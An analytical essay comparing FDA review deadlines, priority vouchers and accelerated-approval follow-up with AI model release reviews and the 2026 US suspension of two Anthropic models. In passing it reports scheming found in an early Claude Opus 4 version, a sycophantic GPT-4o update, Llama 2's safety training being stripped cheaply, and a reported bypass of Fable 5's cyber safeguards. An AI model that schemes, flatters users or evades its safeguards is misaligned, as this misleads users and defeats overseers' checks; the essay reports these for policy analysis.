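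The researchers knew about this problem. According to Harvard Magazine, they found that drugs approved just before the deadline were no more likely than others to be the first of their kind or to have gone before an advisory committee. The comparison group also includes drugs approved after the deadline, many of which were presumably difficult too. In the 2012 study, they matched drugs on characteristics that might predict a last-minute approval. They also compared the last-minute approvals with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992 and reported that the results agreed with their main finding.

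That last comparison offers limited reassurance because reviews in the late 1980s were so slow that a drug approved within 12 months was probably unusually easy to review. Such a drug would likely have fewer problems than one approved after 12 months of review in 1995, whether or not there was a deadline.

Later studies support both explanations. In a 2017 JAMA article, Nicholas Downing and colleagues examined 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (interval 1.2 to 3.1). This effect is smaller than Carpenter's, but it comes from a separate team. The team also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half as many safety events as the rest, as one would expect if easy drugs go through quickly.

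The most recent evidence comes from *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, which Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues published online in December 2025. They followed 560 drugs, approved from 2001 to 2019, until the end of 2024. The FDA took safety action on 130 of them. They mainly studied a 2007 law that gave the agency more power over drugs already on sale, and their abstract doesn't compare drugs approved near the deadline with others. But they also examined review length for 260 of the later drugs. For those whose review had lasted more than 400 days, the time to the first safety action was about one-sixth as long as for the others.

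Long reviews can't plausibly make drugs dangerous, so the most likely reason is that reviewers spend longer on drugs that already look troublesome. That makes the innocent explanation of Carpenter's result more believable, but it doesn't rule out harm from rushing. Drugs on two of the FDA's faster routes, fast track and breakthrough therapy, also faced earlier safety action. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* notes that the study wasn't designed to establish causes, and that only 1.4 percent of the drugs were withdrawn for safety. That is about eight drugs, so studies of withdrawals have little data.

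Deadlines clearly change when the FDA approves drugs. They may well let some safety problems through, but probably fewer than the first odds ratios suggest. Even Carpenter and colleagues allow that the deadlines may have done more good than harm. Their safety comparison also covers only approved drugs, so it can't show whether an approaching deadline makes reviewers more likely to approve a drug.

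### A review in one or two months

In June 2025 FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced "national priority vouchers" for drugs that served national interests, for example by meeting a large unmet medical need, being made in the United States or costing less. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026) reports that companies with a voucher were to get a decision in one to two months instead of the usual six to ten. The legal standard for approval stayed the same.

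Outsiders had several reasons to think they could predict the verdicts of the FDA's national priority voucher program. In January 2026 the Associated Press reported that White House announcements of price cuts had repeatedly come with vouchers for the companies involved. Senior officials, not the staff who had reviewed the data, voted on approval. Two officials in line to sign the approvals declined because they had doubts about the program's legality. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), a later account, describes the process in milder terms. In that account, the review team made an independent recommendation, a council of senior officials discussed it, and the relevant FDA center made the final decision.

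Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill shows how hard it is to interpret a correct forecast. The company received its voucher around the time it agreed to cut prices. It wanted the FDA to finish the initial check of the file, which normally takes 60 days, in one week, and they settled on two weeks. One person involved told the Associated Press that data on the drug's chemistry seemed to be missing, and that a senior official said it was acceptable to overlook the regulations if the science was sound. In January, Lilly's chief executive told a conference that he expected approval in the second quarter. The FDA did approve the pill, which someone might have predicted from either good trial results or the price announcement.

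But Reuters reported in January that the agency had delayed decisions on four of at least seven voucher drugs under review. Reviewers put off a decision on Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield by more than a month after reports of a seizure, a blood clot and a death. They also wanted more time for bitopertin, Disc Medicine's drug for a rare blood disorder, because they had doubts about the trial data and were checking whether people might abuse the drug.

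In February the FDA rejected bitopertin. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA rejects Disc's rare disease drug despite commissioner's voucher*, the agency accepted that the drug had met the main goal of its 75-patient trial but objected that this goal was a surrogate endpoint. The decision took four months, and Bloomberg's *Rare Malady Drug Goes From FDA Priority to Reject in Four Months* (2026) treated it as a sign of growing uncertainty at the agency.

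The FDA's rejection of Disc's drug surprised the whole industry, which is good evidence that a voucher didn't guarantee approval. Peter Pitts, a former FDA official, took it as proof that "the system works." It is weaker evidence that the reviewers' findings decided the matter, because a verdict can also be hard to predict when a senior official changes his mind. BioSpace's *Disc's FDA Rejection Raises Questions About Commissioner's Vouchers* points out that the FDA already knew the facts behind its objection when it awarded the voucher. Vinay Prasad, the senior official who led the voucher committee, had signaled his opposition in December, when the review team was still asking for more time.

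By November 2026, according to McGovern, the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs that received them, some at least eight months sooner than usual. Nine others were still in the program. The remaining drug was presumably bitopertin, and the table is based on the assumption that it was the only one refused.

| | Ordinary reviews | Voucher reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Promised time | 6 or 10 months | 1 to 2 months |
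| Decisions on time | 96% of goals met in 2025 | 4 of at least 7 delayed by January 2026 |
| Approved | 76% of priority and 68% of standard applications in the first round | 12 of 13 |
| Information per verdict | 0.80 and 0.90 bits | 0.39 bits |

The faster program had less predictable dates. Its verdicts seemed more predictable, but that difference could easily be luck. If each of the 13 drugs had had the 76 percent chance of approval typical of priority drugs, the FDA would still have approved at least 12 of them about 14 percent of the time.

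The way drugs were selected weakens the comparison further. Two people told the Associated Press that FDA staff had chosen some of the early drugs because they would be quick to vet. The first approval was for a generic form of amoxicillin, an old antibiotic, and another was for Casgevy, a gene therapy already on sale for sickle cell disease. Those approvals can be explained without political influence.

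The target seems to have been unrealistic for any difficult review. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's office of new drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers," according to RAPS's *DIA*. The drug center had also lost a fifth of its staff in a year, so a staff shortage may have caused some of the delays. The agency has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the program, which the health department denies. Career scientists have reportedly taken back control of the timelines for the remaining nine drugs. The verdicts on those drugs could be a useful comparison, although the easiest drugs have probably already gone through.

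### A party before the tests were finished

The best-known case of an AI release that looked settled beforehand is OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, which had a single week of safety tests and a party planned in advance. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the safety staff had worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. Working from incomplete data, they first judged the model safe enough to release. According to the Journal's sources, a later analysis found that the model's persuasiveness exceeded OpenAI's internal standard. OpenAI's assessment, published in August, rated persuasion a "medium" risk, a level at which its rules allowed release.

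The party is weaker evidence than people often assume, because a company that thinks a model has a 95 percent chance of passing can reasonably book the room and cancel if necessary. The short test period is a more serious problem. The testers had a week and incomplete data, so they were less likely to find a reason to cancel, and the date was already public by the time anyone could check their work.

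OpenAI released the main model on schedule but did hold back a new, riskier voice feature. It demonstrated the feature at the launch and planned to offer it to a small group of users within weeks. In June it postponed that by a month, partly to improve the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content and partly to prepare its computers for the demand.

### AI releases that a review changed

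Something similar has happened several times since. In the clearest cases from 2025 and 2026, the developer still released the model in some form, but a safety concern changed the release date, the model itself or who could use it.

In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to paying ChatGPT users. It withheld the underlying model from its API while it studied whether people could use the model for mass persuasion. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May only after further training to correct the scheming that Apollo Research had found in an early version. Anthropic also added stronger protections against help with biological and similar weapons, because it could no longer rule out from its tests that the model needed them.

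The clearest case of a postponement is OpenAI's open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In July 2025, about a week before the planned launch, chief executive Sam Altman announced a delay for more safety tests, explaining that nobody can take back a model's weights after release. OpenAI's researchers trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. These versions stayed below the company's threshold for high risk, and OpenAI released the model on August 5. The delay of about three weeks didn't change the verdict, but afterward the company had a much better reason for its decision to release. OpenAI had already postponed the model in June for reasons unrelated to safety, so even in this case not all of the lost time was due to caution.

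In April 2026 Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave access only to a limited group of organizations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

| Release | Date changed | Model or access changed |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research, February 2025 | Only for software developers | Developers had to wait |
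| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Not known | More training and stronger protections |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, August 2025 | About three weeks later | No change announced |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No public release at first | Selected organizations only |

The companies made all these decisions themselves, unlike the government's June 2026 restrictions on AI models. These cases involve a small share of the models that the large developers released in those two years, and the companies chose which cases to publicize. An outsider who predicted release every time would nearly always have been right. But Claude Opus 4 also illustrates the selection problem. A developer can keep retraining a model until it passes, so the final verdicts would look predictable even if every early version had failed.

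For AI, the conditions placed on a release are probably a better guide than the verdict to whether a review matters. If a company released every model but chose among four equally likely levels of access, each decision would convey two bits of information, while a yes-or-no verdict conveys at most one. For the review to matter, though, its safety findings would have to determine the choice. Companies also limit access because they are short of computing power, want to charge more, or want the publicity of having a model considered too dangerous to sell. A company could make its motives easier to check by recording, before the tests begin, which level of access it expects to offer.

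## Does later correction make up for what the review let through?

A regulator that approves a cancer drug because it shrinks tumors is relying on being able to check the drug later and withdraw it if it fails. An AI company that releases a model after a week of tests is doing the same. This works only if somebody finishes the follow-up study and somebody with authority acts on the result. It also requires that few people are hurt before then, and that the harm can be undone or at least kept small.

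Accelerated approval has relied on later correction for longer than any other program, and its gains are large. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that, by 2022, early access to cancer drugs through this route had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients, an average of about three and a half months each. Merck says the route brought its cancer drug Keytruda to patients about three years sooner.

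Gains like these can offset many mistakes. Suppose 100 drugs reach the market three years early, and each treats 1,000 patients a year. If 43 of them lengthen each patient's life by four months, patients gain 43 × 3 × 1,000 × 4 = 516,000 months from the early start. If the other 57 shorten each patient's life by one month, patients lose 57,000 months a year. Withdrawing those 57 drugs after four years leaves a net gain of 288,000 months. If nobody ever withdraws them, the losses exceed the gain after about nine years. Early approval can therefore still be worthwhile when correction is slow, but not when harmful drugs stay on sale indefinitely.

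### How many drugs turned out to help

Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit* describes a 2024 JAMA study of accelerated approvals for cancer drugs. The study included 46 approvals with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown longer life or better quality of life for about 20 of them (43 percent), yet the FDA had converted 29 (63 percent) to full approval. At least nine therefore won full approval without showing either benefit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, 22 percent had been withdrawn and 15 percent were awaiting a decision.

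In March 2025, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues published a larger study, *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, which traced 166 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 102 had become full approvals, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were pending. In 34 of the 102 full approvals, the drug had lengthened life. Only 35 of the confirmatory trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement. If the withdrawn drugs are counted as failures, 26 percent of the drugs with a final outcome had lengthened life.

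The other 74 percent may still have been useful, since some trials are too small to detect a survival gain and some let patients switch treatments, which can hide one. On a European scale that combines treatment outcomes, side effects and quality of life, 46 of 98 confirmatory trials showed a high benefit and 23 a low one.

Drugs that lengthened life took a median of 2.2 years to receive full approval, compared with 3.7 years for the rest. This is partly reassuring, because patients wait the least time for proof about the drugs that help most, but it also means they take the doubtful ones for longest without that proof. Drugs that carried a black-box warning from the start took 4.6 years, compared with 2.9 for those without one.

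Among drugs that eventually converted, those that took longer were less likely to have lengthened life. Three-quarters of the drugs that lengthened life had converted within 3.4 years, while half of the others were still waiting at 3.7 years. Of these drugs, one still waiting at 3.7 years had at most about a one-in-five chance of being one that lengthened life, down from one in three at the start.

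Reviewers can partly predict which drugs will fail. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, found that the odds of withdrawal were 4.6 times as high for drugs whose early trials had scored low on the European scale (interval 1.5 to 14.3). But 86 of the 130 scored drugs had low scores. Comparing the two studies suggests that about 62 of those 86 still won full approval, so refusing every low scorer would have blocked many more drugs that went on to full approval than drugs that failed. Giving low scorers the tightest follow-up deadlines would make more sense.

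### Trials that never finish

Once a drug is on sale, the company earns money from it whether or not the confirmatory trial makes progress. Patients also have less reason to join a trial that might give them the older treatment when a doctor can prescribe the new one. Eglovitch (2023), in *Study*, reported that more than half of confirmatory trials had missed their due dates, with few consequences for the companies. Kaltenboeck and colleagues add that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programs, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs whose trials were behind their original schedule.

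The lymphoma drug Folotyn is an extreme case. The FDA approved it in 2009 with no confirmatory trial under way. The drug then became part of normal treatment, which made it harder to recruit patients for a trial, and another manufacturer took it over. The current confirmatory trial should finish in 2030, 21 years after approval.

In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne, based on a trace of dystrophin. Its maker has also missed the deadline for confirmatory data and still sells the drug. In November 2025 the company published results for two similar drugs it makes. After 96 weeks, there was no statistically significant difference in climbing stairs between boys taking the drugs and boys taking a placebo. The company still plans to seek full approval.

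Late studies are a problem outside accelerated approval too. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases that the FDA approved in 2021 over the objections of some of its experts, who objected partly to the limited safety data. The agency therefore ordered a long safety study of 300 patients. By the fall of 2025, the company had enrolled 21. Meanwhile, the FDA identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to the drug. Liver damage was one of the harms the study was meant to measure. In April 2026, with the study still far from finished, the agency proposed withdrawing the drug.

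Accelerated approval requires a company to find out whether patients benefit from its drug, but many cancer drugs are approved without that requirement. According to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, a 2026 JAMA study found that most approvals over two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogate endpoints.

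### Acting on a bad result

The myeloma drug Pepaxto is the usual example of fast correction. The FDA approved it on February 26, 2021. In July the agency warned that patients taking it in the confirmatory trial seemed more likely to die, and in October its maker, Oncopeptides, took it off the US market. Pink Sheet's *Istodax’s Lymphoma Accelerated Approval Indication Falls Victim To Failed Confirmatory Trial* links to a report that the withdrawal was announced 239 days after approval, the shortest interval up to that time.

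But Pepaxto's approval lasted much longer. Oncopeptides changed its mind in early 2022 and fought to keep the approval. *Withdrawn*, FDA's list of withdrawn cancer approvals, gives the withdrawal date as February 23, 2024, three days short of three years after approval.

Correction was slow for Istodax as a treatment for a rare lymphoma. The FDA approved this use in June 2011, and it stayed on the label until July 2021, after a trial failed to show that the drug delayed the disease's progression. Correction took longer for Istodax than for Pepaxto mainly because its trial reported later. Oncopeptides had finished recruiting for its trial before the FDA approved Pepaxto, so the unfavorable results came within months.

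Even after a bad result, withdrawal can take from a month to almost four years, according to a study of four withdrawn uses of cancer drugs reported by Craven (2025) in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*. Companies seldom fight a withdrawal, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues count only three formal appeals. The appeal over Avastin for breast cancer took 11 months, and the one over HPC, the drug for preventing premature birth, took 30.

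Sometimes the FDA itself hesitates. In 2024, trials of Ocaliva, a drug for a liver disease, failed to show that it reduced deaths or liver transplants, although a comparison with untreated patients outside the trials was more favorable. The agency refused full approval but left the drug on sale while it considered more data, then asked the company to withdraw it in 2025 after finding more safety problems. The FDA even broadened its approval of Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, after the confirmatory trial missed its main goal. It granted full approval for boys who could walk and extended accelerated approval to those who couldn't. Several patients later died of liver failure.

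Withdrawal can also be a mistake, or at least premature. Iressa, Mylotarg and Blenrep are on the FDA's list of withdrawn cancer approvals, but the agency later approved all three again, for different patients, at a different dose or in new combinations. A rule that removed every drug after its first failed trial would stop some useful research, as an overly strict review does.

### Patients treated in the meantime

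RAPS's *Study* reports that Ravi Parikh and colleagues tried to measure how many patients received drugs that later failed. They looked at five uses of three cancer drugs, all withdrawn after negative trials. The median time between approval and withdrawal was 46 months. During that time, doctors chose one of these drugs in 26 percent of the treatments they started for those cancers. The share was highest in stomach cancer, at 41 percent.

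That study includes only drugs that failed. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a broader estimate that 17 percent of Medicare patients who took a cancer drug with accelerated approval took one that was later withdrawn. Most of these patients presumably lost less than one might assume from that figure, because many of the drugs were about as good as the treatment they replaced.

Doctors sometimes cut back on a drug before the regulator acts. In the study by Parikh and colleagues, the drugs' share of new treatments fell from 35.5 percent before the negative results came out to 15.7 percent between publication and withdrawal. Publishing negative results can therefore cut a drug's share of new treatments by more than half before withdrawal, provided that someone finishes the trial.

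Later correction can't give patients back the time they lost. The FDA granted the lung cancer drug Zepzelca accelerated approval in June 2020 and withdrew it on September 30, 2026. Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, reports that patients who took it alone lived a median of 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 months on chemotherapy. Serious side effects from treatment were less common with Zepzelca (35 percent versus 64 percent), so some patients might reasonably have chosen it anyway. But for almost six years, they had to choose without knowing about the difference in survival.

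Other harms are more clearly permanent. In 2026 the maker of the cancer drug Tazverik withdrew it because it was causing new blood cancers. The FDA had known about this risk when it approved the drug in 2020, but put the rate at 1.7 percent. In a later trial, 18 of 318 patients taking Tazverik (5.7 percent) developed one of these cancers, and nobody in the comparison group did. Three of the 18 died, and 14 of the others had not recovered. Follow-up revealed the danger and led to the drug's withdrawal, but some of the cancers appeared after patients had stopped taking it.

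### What the 2022 reform changed

In December 2022, after the dispute over aducanumab, Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval. The FDA may now require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants such an approval. Companies must report on their progress every 180 days instead of once a year. If a trial fails or stalls, the agency can use a shorter withdrawal procedure, in which the company gets an explanation, a meeting and a written appeal instead of a formal hearing. The FDA withdrew approval of Pepaxto, the first contested case under this procedure, seven months after proposing to do so.

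The FDA has said it will normally count a trial as under way once patients have begun to enroll, if the company is making progress toward a reasonable completion date. It still makes exceptions, as when it approved elamipretide for Barth syndrome in September 2025 and gave the company until early 2026 to start enrolling. The company had planned to pay for the trial by selling a voucher it would receive with the approval.

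There is good reason to want trials to start early. In the study by Tibau and colleagues, drugs whose trials were under way at approval took 2.8 years to convert, compared with 5.6 for those whose trials had not started. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports a similar gap in the FDA's cancer data, 3 years compared with 4.9. But part of the gap arises because conversion time is measured from approval, so a trial that began a year before approval finishes a year sooner by that measure than an equally long trial that began at approval. Companies may also start trials early when they expect good results.

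An effect of the law is harder to see. Citeline's *FDORA Effect?* found that 10 of the 11 new products with accelerated approval in 2023 had a confirmatory study under way or finished when the FDA approved them. But *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* puts the older figure for cancer drugs at 100 of 133. If that rate had not changed, the chance of at least 10 of 11 products having such a study at approval would still have been about 20 percent.

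Withdrawals became faster, but mostly before the reform. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an average time from approval to withdrawal for cancer drugs of 9.5 years from 1992 to 2013 and 3.2 years from 2014 to 2024. The FDA's list shows seven cancer withdrawals each in 2021 and 2022, before the law took effect, as the agency worked through a backlog of approvals with failed or missing trials. There were four in 2023 and five in 2024. BioCentury's *FDA’s April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026) reports that the next one came in April 2026.

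At first, the 2026 withdrawals look like better evidence for the reform. HealthTree's *FDA Withdraws Selinexor (Xpovio) Approval for People with DLBCL* (2026) gives the withdrawal date for Xpovio, OncLive's *FDA Withdraws Indication for Adagrasib Plus Cetuximab* (2026) gives the date for Krazati, and Pharma Now's *FDA Withdraws Ixchiq Chikungunya Vaccine Accelerated Approval, Updating Infectious Disease AA Registry* (2026) gives the date for the vaccine Ixchiq.

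| Product and use | Accelerated approval | Withdrawal | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ixchiq, chikungunya vaccine | November 2023 | January 2026 | 2.2 years |
| Xpovio, a lymphoma | 2020 | April 2026 | About 6 years |
| Tazverik, a sarcoma and a lymphoma | 2020 | 2026 | About 6 years |
| Krazati, colorectal cancer | June 2024 | September 2026 | 2.2 years |
| Zepzelca, small cell lung cancer | June 2020 | September 2026 | 6.3 years |

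Both products approved after the reform lasted 2.2 years, and the three approved before it lasted about six. But a product approved in 2023 or 2024 could not have lasted six years by 2026, so any withdrawal by then was bound to be quick. A fairer test would take every drug approved in 2023, count how many had a final outcome within three years, and do the same for 2018.

The system worked roughly as Congress intended with Krazati. Its confirmatory trial had begun years before approval. Tumors shrank in 47 percent of patients taking Krazati with a second drug and in 16 percent of those on chemotherapy, but median survival was almost identical, at 21.6 and 21.7 months. The FDA removed the approval within months of the final results.

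### Aircraft repaired after delivery

The military can often fix a faulty weapon, which no one can do for a patient who took the wrong drug, but the repairs can be expensive. The Pentagon began buying production models of the F-35 fighter in 2007, before most of its flight testing was done. Frank Kendall later called that decision "acquisition malpractice" while he was the Pentagon's acting head of weapons buying. As tests revealed cracks and other faults, the manufacturer had to change both the planes on the production line and those already delivered. In 2013 Congress's auditors put the cost of this rework at $1.7 billion for aircraft bought under the first ten annual contracts.

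The rework came to less than half of 1 percent of the nearly $400 billion that developing and buying the planes was expected to cost. But that estimate covered only the rework that officials could foresee in 2013, and pilots couldn't use the early planes for everything the services had bought them to do. Both facts weaken the argument that the rework was a fair price for getting planes sooner. The Pentagon didn't approve full production until March 2024, by which time the manufacturer had delivered nearly a thousand aircraft. A serious fault that testers found late would have affected almost all of them.

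The mine-resistant vehicles that the United States sent to Iraq are a much stronger argument for fielding equipment early. Their V-shaped hulls deflect the blast from a bomb buried in the road. Marines there urgently requested more than a thousand of them in early 2005, but the request stalled in the military bureaucracy while roadside bombs continued to kill troops in less protected vehicles. In May 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the vehicles the Pentagon's top purchasing priority. The Pentagon bought several designs at once and ordered thousands of vehicles before it had finished testing them.

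Testers left much of the work on reliability and handling until production was under way, but they first tested what mattered most, blast protection, by setting off explosives under sample vehicles. The designs also relied on proven technology. Some problems appeared later, especially in Afghanistan, where the heavy vehicles were prone to roll over on poor roads. The military then improved the suspension on some vehicles and bought a lighter model.

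Pentagon officials credited the vehicles with saving thousands of lives. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan disputed this in 2012, arguing that the vehicles had saved few more lives than cheaper, medium-armored ones would have. Their objection is to the choice of vehicle and its price. Even if they are right, troops needed better protection immediately, and another year of handling tests would have left many of them in vehicles already known to be dangerous. The F-35 program had no comparable emergency in 2007, and its technology was far less mature.

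### Hosted models and published weights

How easily a company can correct an AI model after release depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts a model on its own computers can change its instructions, restrict its users or replace it within hours. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o after an April 2025 update made the model sycophantic. Hosting also made the 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models possible.

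But a hosted model can reach far more people than a drug before anyone notices a problem. A drug that 10,000 patients take every day for four years adds up to 14.6 million patient-days, while a chatbot that 100 million people use every day reaches 400 million user-days in four days. Most conversations carry much less risk than a dose of a cancer drug, but a quick rollback doesn't by itself mean that few people were exposed.

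A rollback also doesn't undo the effects of earlier answers. A user may already have stopped taking a medicine on the model's advice, a programmer may have put its faulty code into a product, and a criminal may have saved the instructions it gave him. The company can stop further harm only if it knows about the problem. It would notice a sudden change in tone within days, but might go a year without noticing that the model gives slightly worse medical advice to one group of people.

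Users may also resist the correction. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Doctors stopped using failed cancer drugs after seeing the trial results, but people who enjoy a flattering chatbot may want to keep it.

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can't recall the copies or see how people use them. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating.

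Developers can correct some faults after publishing a model's weights. If the model gives wrong answers about drug doses, the developer can release a better version, and honest users will generally want it. Outside researchers can also study the weights and may find faults that the developer missed. But a new version doesn't prevent deliberate misuse, because a person who wants a dangerous model has no reason to install the safer one. Safeguards built into the model offer limited protection. In 2023, Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

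Developers can keep some ability to correct problems after release by hosting a model for several months before they publish its weights. During that time, they could find out how it behaves with millions of users and still withdraw it. They would learn less about what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards, so they would still have to rely on tests before publication to assess that danger.

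## Does caution return by another route?

Opponents of speed clauses sometimes predict that if reviewers can't delay a product, people who are worried about it will look for another way to stop it, and that way will probably be cruder and give everyone less warning. This seemed to happen in the United States in June 2026. President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of new AI models, and ten days later a letter from his Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models.

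The sequence fits the prediction but doesn't prove that the disclaimer caused the shutdown. The same thing can happen where reviewers have full power to refuse, as when Medicare declined to pay for most uses of aducanumab.

### The order Trump didn't sign in May

Accounts of the administration's first draft differ over whether it would have forced companies to submit their models. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the full text, which let developers volunteer a model to the government for up to 90 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The draft's classified benchmark covered only cyber abilities, and its disclaimer of licensing and preclearance also appears in the order Trump later signed. The draft contains no power to refuse, although *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that some officials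 had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", which suggests such a power.

Trump was due to sign the draft on May 21 but called off the signing. The night before, his former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly told him that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might later become mandatory. Lennett reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against the draft. Gizmodo mentions another possible explanation, that the leading chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that."

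The order he signed on June 2 was nearly identical to the draft, except that it cut the period of optional government access from 90 days to 30. That cut was all the opponents had won, because the narrow benchmark and the disclaimer were in the draft before they intervened.

Critics disagreed about whether the order was too weak or too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors light regulation, called its voluntary character a "fiction" and warned that it was so open-ended that officials could use it to control much more than security.

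### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, the letter barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals anywhere in the world use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license, with criminal and civil penalties for violations. Lutnick didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a nonprofit's lawsuit over the government's AI rules, says Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and that officials had never before used this export-control authority on an AI model.

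The letter covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it cut off everybody. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter didn't order a general shutdown.

Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the safeguards meant to stop people from using Fable 5 for cyberattacks. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it reviewed had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

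In late June the government let a limited group of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned the next day. ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reports that Anthropic had built a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the company expected it to also block some harmless requests. Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

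### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still offline. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked the company to start with a short list of trusted partners. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. According to Stan, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

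OpenAI agreed and opened the limited preview on June 26, but said publicly that it had wanted a general release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch.

This intervention was gentler than the one against Anthropic because nobody lost a product they were already using. It was also a request, not an order. But OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a competitor, which would make it hard to tell whether the request was also a warning.

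### A framework for participants only

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials wouldn't say what it contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. An official acknowledged that the framework wasn't classified.

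Protect Democracy asked for the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents. By early December, there was no sign that it had published the framework.

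In the meantime the administration added another voluntary arrangement, an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the event the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The accord may improve the companies' own reviews, but it doesn't specify when the government will step in.

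The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement licensing in practice. It argues that the suspension, the limits on GPT-5.6 and the secret framework together let the president decide which models reach the public and when. Lutnick's own words help its case. In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5." A literal license requirement also applied for 18 days, although it came from export law, which the disclaimer doesn't cover.

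It is less clear whether the system amounts to licensing for every developer. The best evidence against this would be a company that declined the review, released a comparable model and suffered no consequences. If companies know they could do that, the framework is voluntary, even if it is secret. After June, few companies would want to test this by declining.

### Did the disclaimer cause the shutdown?

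One explanation is that the administration had left itself no orderly way to pause a model, so it used whatever powers it had. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* makes a version of this argument. The United States had no clear public process for restricting a privately developed model, and export controls were a poor substitute because they normally target particular uses, such as building a weapon.

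The argument about the missing process is convincing, but the disclaimer probably had little to do with it. Deleting the disclaimer wouldn't have given anyone the power to pause a model. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that a president can't create a mandatory licensing system by executive order unless a statute already provides the authority. Agencies also had until August to design the framework, so they had nothing to use on June 12. Even if Trump had signed the May draft on schedule, its 60-day deadline would have fallen on July 20, which was also too late.

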